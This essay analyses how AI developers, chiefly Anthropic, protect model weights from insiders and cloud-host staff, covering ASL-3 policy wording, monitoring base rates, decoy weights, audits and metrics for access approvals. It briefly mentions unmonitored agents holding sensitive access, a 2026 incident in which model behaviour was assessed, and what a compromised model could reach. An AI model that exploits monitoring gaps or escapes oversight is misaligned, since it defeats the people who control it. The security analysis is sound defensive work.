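Anthropic's May 2025 security standard, ASL-3, excluded "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes anyone who can request access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

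Replacing an engineer's standing privilege with the right to request access reduces exposure, but the engineer stays in the group that the definition excludes. The standard therefore does not guarantee protection against anyone who uses a just-in-time system, though Anthropic's two-party control may still stop some of them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access", up to and including the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself.

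Its own plan for that stage is to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. For less dangerous capabilities, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Insiders were previously explicitly excluded, so a plan to detect them is progress, though it is weaker than a promise to stop them.

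Insider theft is hard to detect partly because nearly all employees are honest. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and two are stealing. If monitoring software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees each month, it will flag about 30 honest employees and, on average, 1.8 thieves. Only about one in 18 flagged employees would be a thief, and investigators who have already cleared 17 colleagues may not investigate the next one carefully.

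Fake model weights are a useful addition. Anthropic included them in its October 2024 security plans as bait for intruders. Honest staff have little reason to open them, so an alert that someone has done so is much more likely to be real. But a well-informed insider may know which files are fake.

Log analysis also works only where logs exist. In August 2026, Anthropic's offline monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists a case from that month's report in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

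### The companies that own the machines

Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A technician there can stand next to a machine that holds the weights without a grant from Anthropic's approval system.

After the May 2025 change, a critic argued publicly that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, in which Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. All three hosts are large companies with a motive to take a rival's model, and an espionage team at one of them could, with an executive's support, get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines. The critic argued that present hardware can't keep the weights secret from skilled people with that access. The critic thought an attempt unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk in the following year, but the promise applied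 however likely an attack was.

Anthropic employees gave several answers:

- The ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment, with no exceptions for particular hosts.
- The policy excludes the scenario, because it treats people with this kind of access at a host as sophisticated insiders.
- A large company is very unlikely to send a team to steal from its own partner.
- At the models' current level, the main concern is individuals and small groups of terrorists, who don't have such access.

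The disagreement was about the meaning of "insider". The critic, and others the critic had asked, took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, but the policy's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights". If that includes everyone at a host who can reach the machines, the excluded group might be, by the critic's estimate, 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

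One Anthropic employee replied that they had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and couldn't find out why the policy was worded differently. That narrower reading shrinks the excluded group but weakens the second answer, because a host's executive without authorisation is then an ordinary attacker whom the standard has to cover. The employee accepted that host staff with physical access but no authorisation were in scope. They believed the protections were good enough, but didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

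Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its cloud servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims about access. The critic answered that someone who can tamper with the hardware doesn't need to log in. Thiergart and colleagues partly support this answer, noting that makers of AI accelerators don't promise protection against physical attacks.

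The critic interpreted the policy's text better than Anthropic's staff did, but the staff were probably right that such a theft is unlikely. Neither point shows how well the weights are protected at the hosts. The same dispute would be harder to have again under the current policy, because its recommendations call for strong arguments about safety and its main table doesn't list attackers individually. The policy also suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights, but no such regime binds the three hosts today.

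The 2025 standard already requires hosts to protect against their own insiders and to keep Anthropic's systems logically separate. Releasing decryption keys only to approved hardware would reduce how much Anthropic has to trust a host's administrators, though physical tampering would remain a risk. A developer could also require the host to have two people present whenever someone opens a machine that holds weights, and to alert the developer each time. These measures are the host's equivalents of two-party control and a log entry, and they work only if the developer can check that the host follows them.

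### What outsiders have examined

Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls. Anthropic reported that the auditors suggested important improvements, but did not say what they were. It also hires penetration testers, who try to break in as an attacker would.

Outside researchers have mostly studied other questions. Anthropic (2025) gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, all the redacted text of a pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI (2026) arranged for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess how its models had behaved. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings about the incident.

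| Outside work | What it examined | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's certifications | General security management and controls | How carefully people approve access to weights |
| Audit of the initial ASL-3 design | Whether the planned controls made sense | Whether they work in daily use |
| Penetration tests at Anthropic | Whether testers could break in | The results, which Anthropic hasn't published |
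| METR's review in 2025 | A risk report and its redactions | Records of actual access |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The behaviour of models | Access controls |
| CrowdStrike at OpenAI | Key findings about one incident | Ordinary requests and approvals |

Under Anthropic's current policy, a third party will check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The reviewer would then see nearly everything and publish an assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

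Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress listed questions the company hadn't fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### Figures that developers could publish

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many grants it issues, how many requests its approvers refuse or how many exceptions are open. All of these figures would be useful, although any of them could mislead.

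*Own analysis.*

| Figure | What it would help outsiders judge | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grants per month and their length | Whether requests are rare enough to review properly | It also falls if staff use a standing account instead |
| Share of requests refused | Whether approvers ever say no | Honest, well-prepared requests also produce a low rate |
| Accounts with standing access, including service accounts | How much access needs no request | One account may reach one checkpoint or all of them |
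| Open exceptions and the age of the oldest | Whether exceptions end | It leaves out those that nobody filed |
| Host staff who can open the machines | How many people are beyond the developer's own checks | It takes no account of encryption |

Anthropic has removed details of its two-party control from public reports for safety reasons. A list of current exceptions would help an attacker, but totals of exceptions from six months earlier would help much less. An outside reviewer could see the details in private and confirm the totals.

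The refusal rate is the hardest figure to interpret. If approvers refuse none of 1,300 requests in a year, either all the requests were legitimate or nobody read them. A company can find out which by sending false requests as a test. If approvers catch 14 of 20, their estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. For the company to show with 95% confidence that approvers catch at least 95% of false requests, they would have to catch 59 in a row.

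Spread over a year, that is a little more than one test a week, or about one request in 23. Approvers who know this have a reason to keep reading requests, because they can now expect to see false ones. The result would apply only to the kinds of false request that the testers think of.
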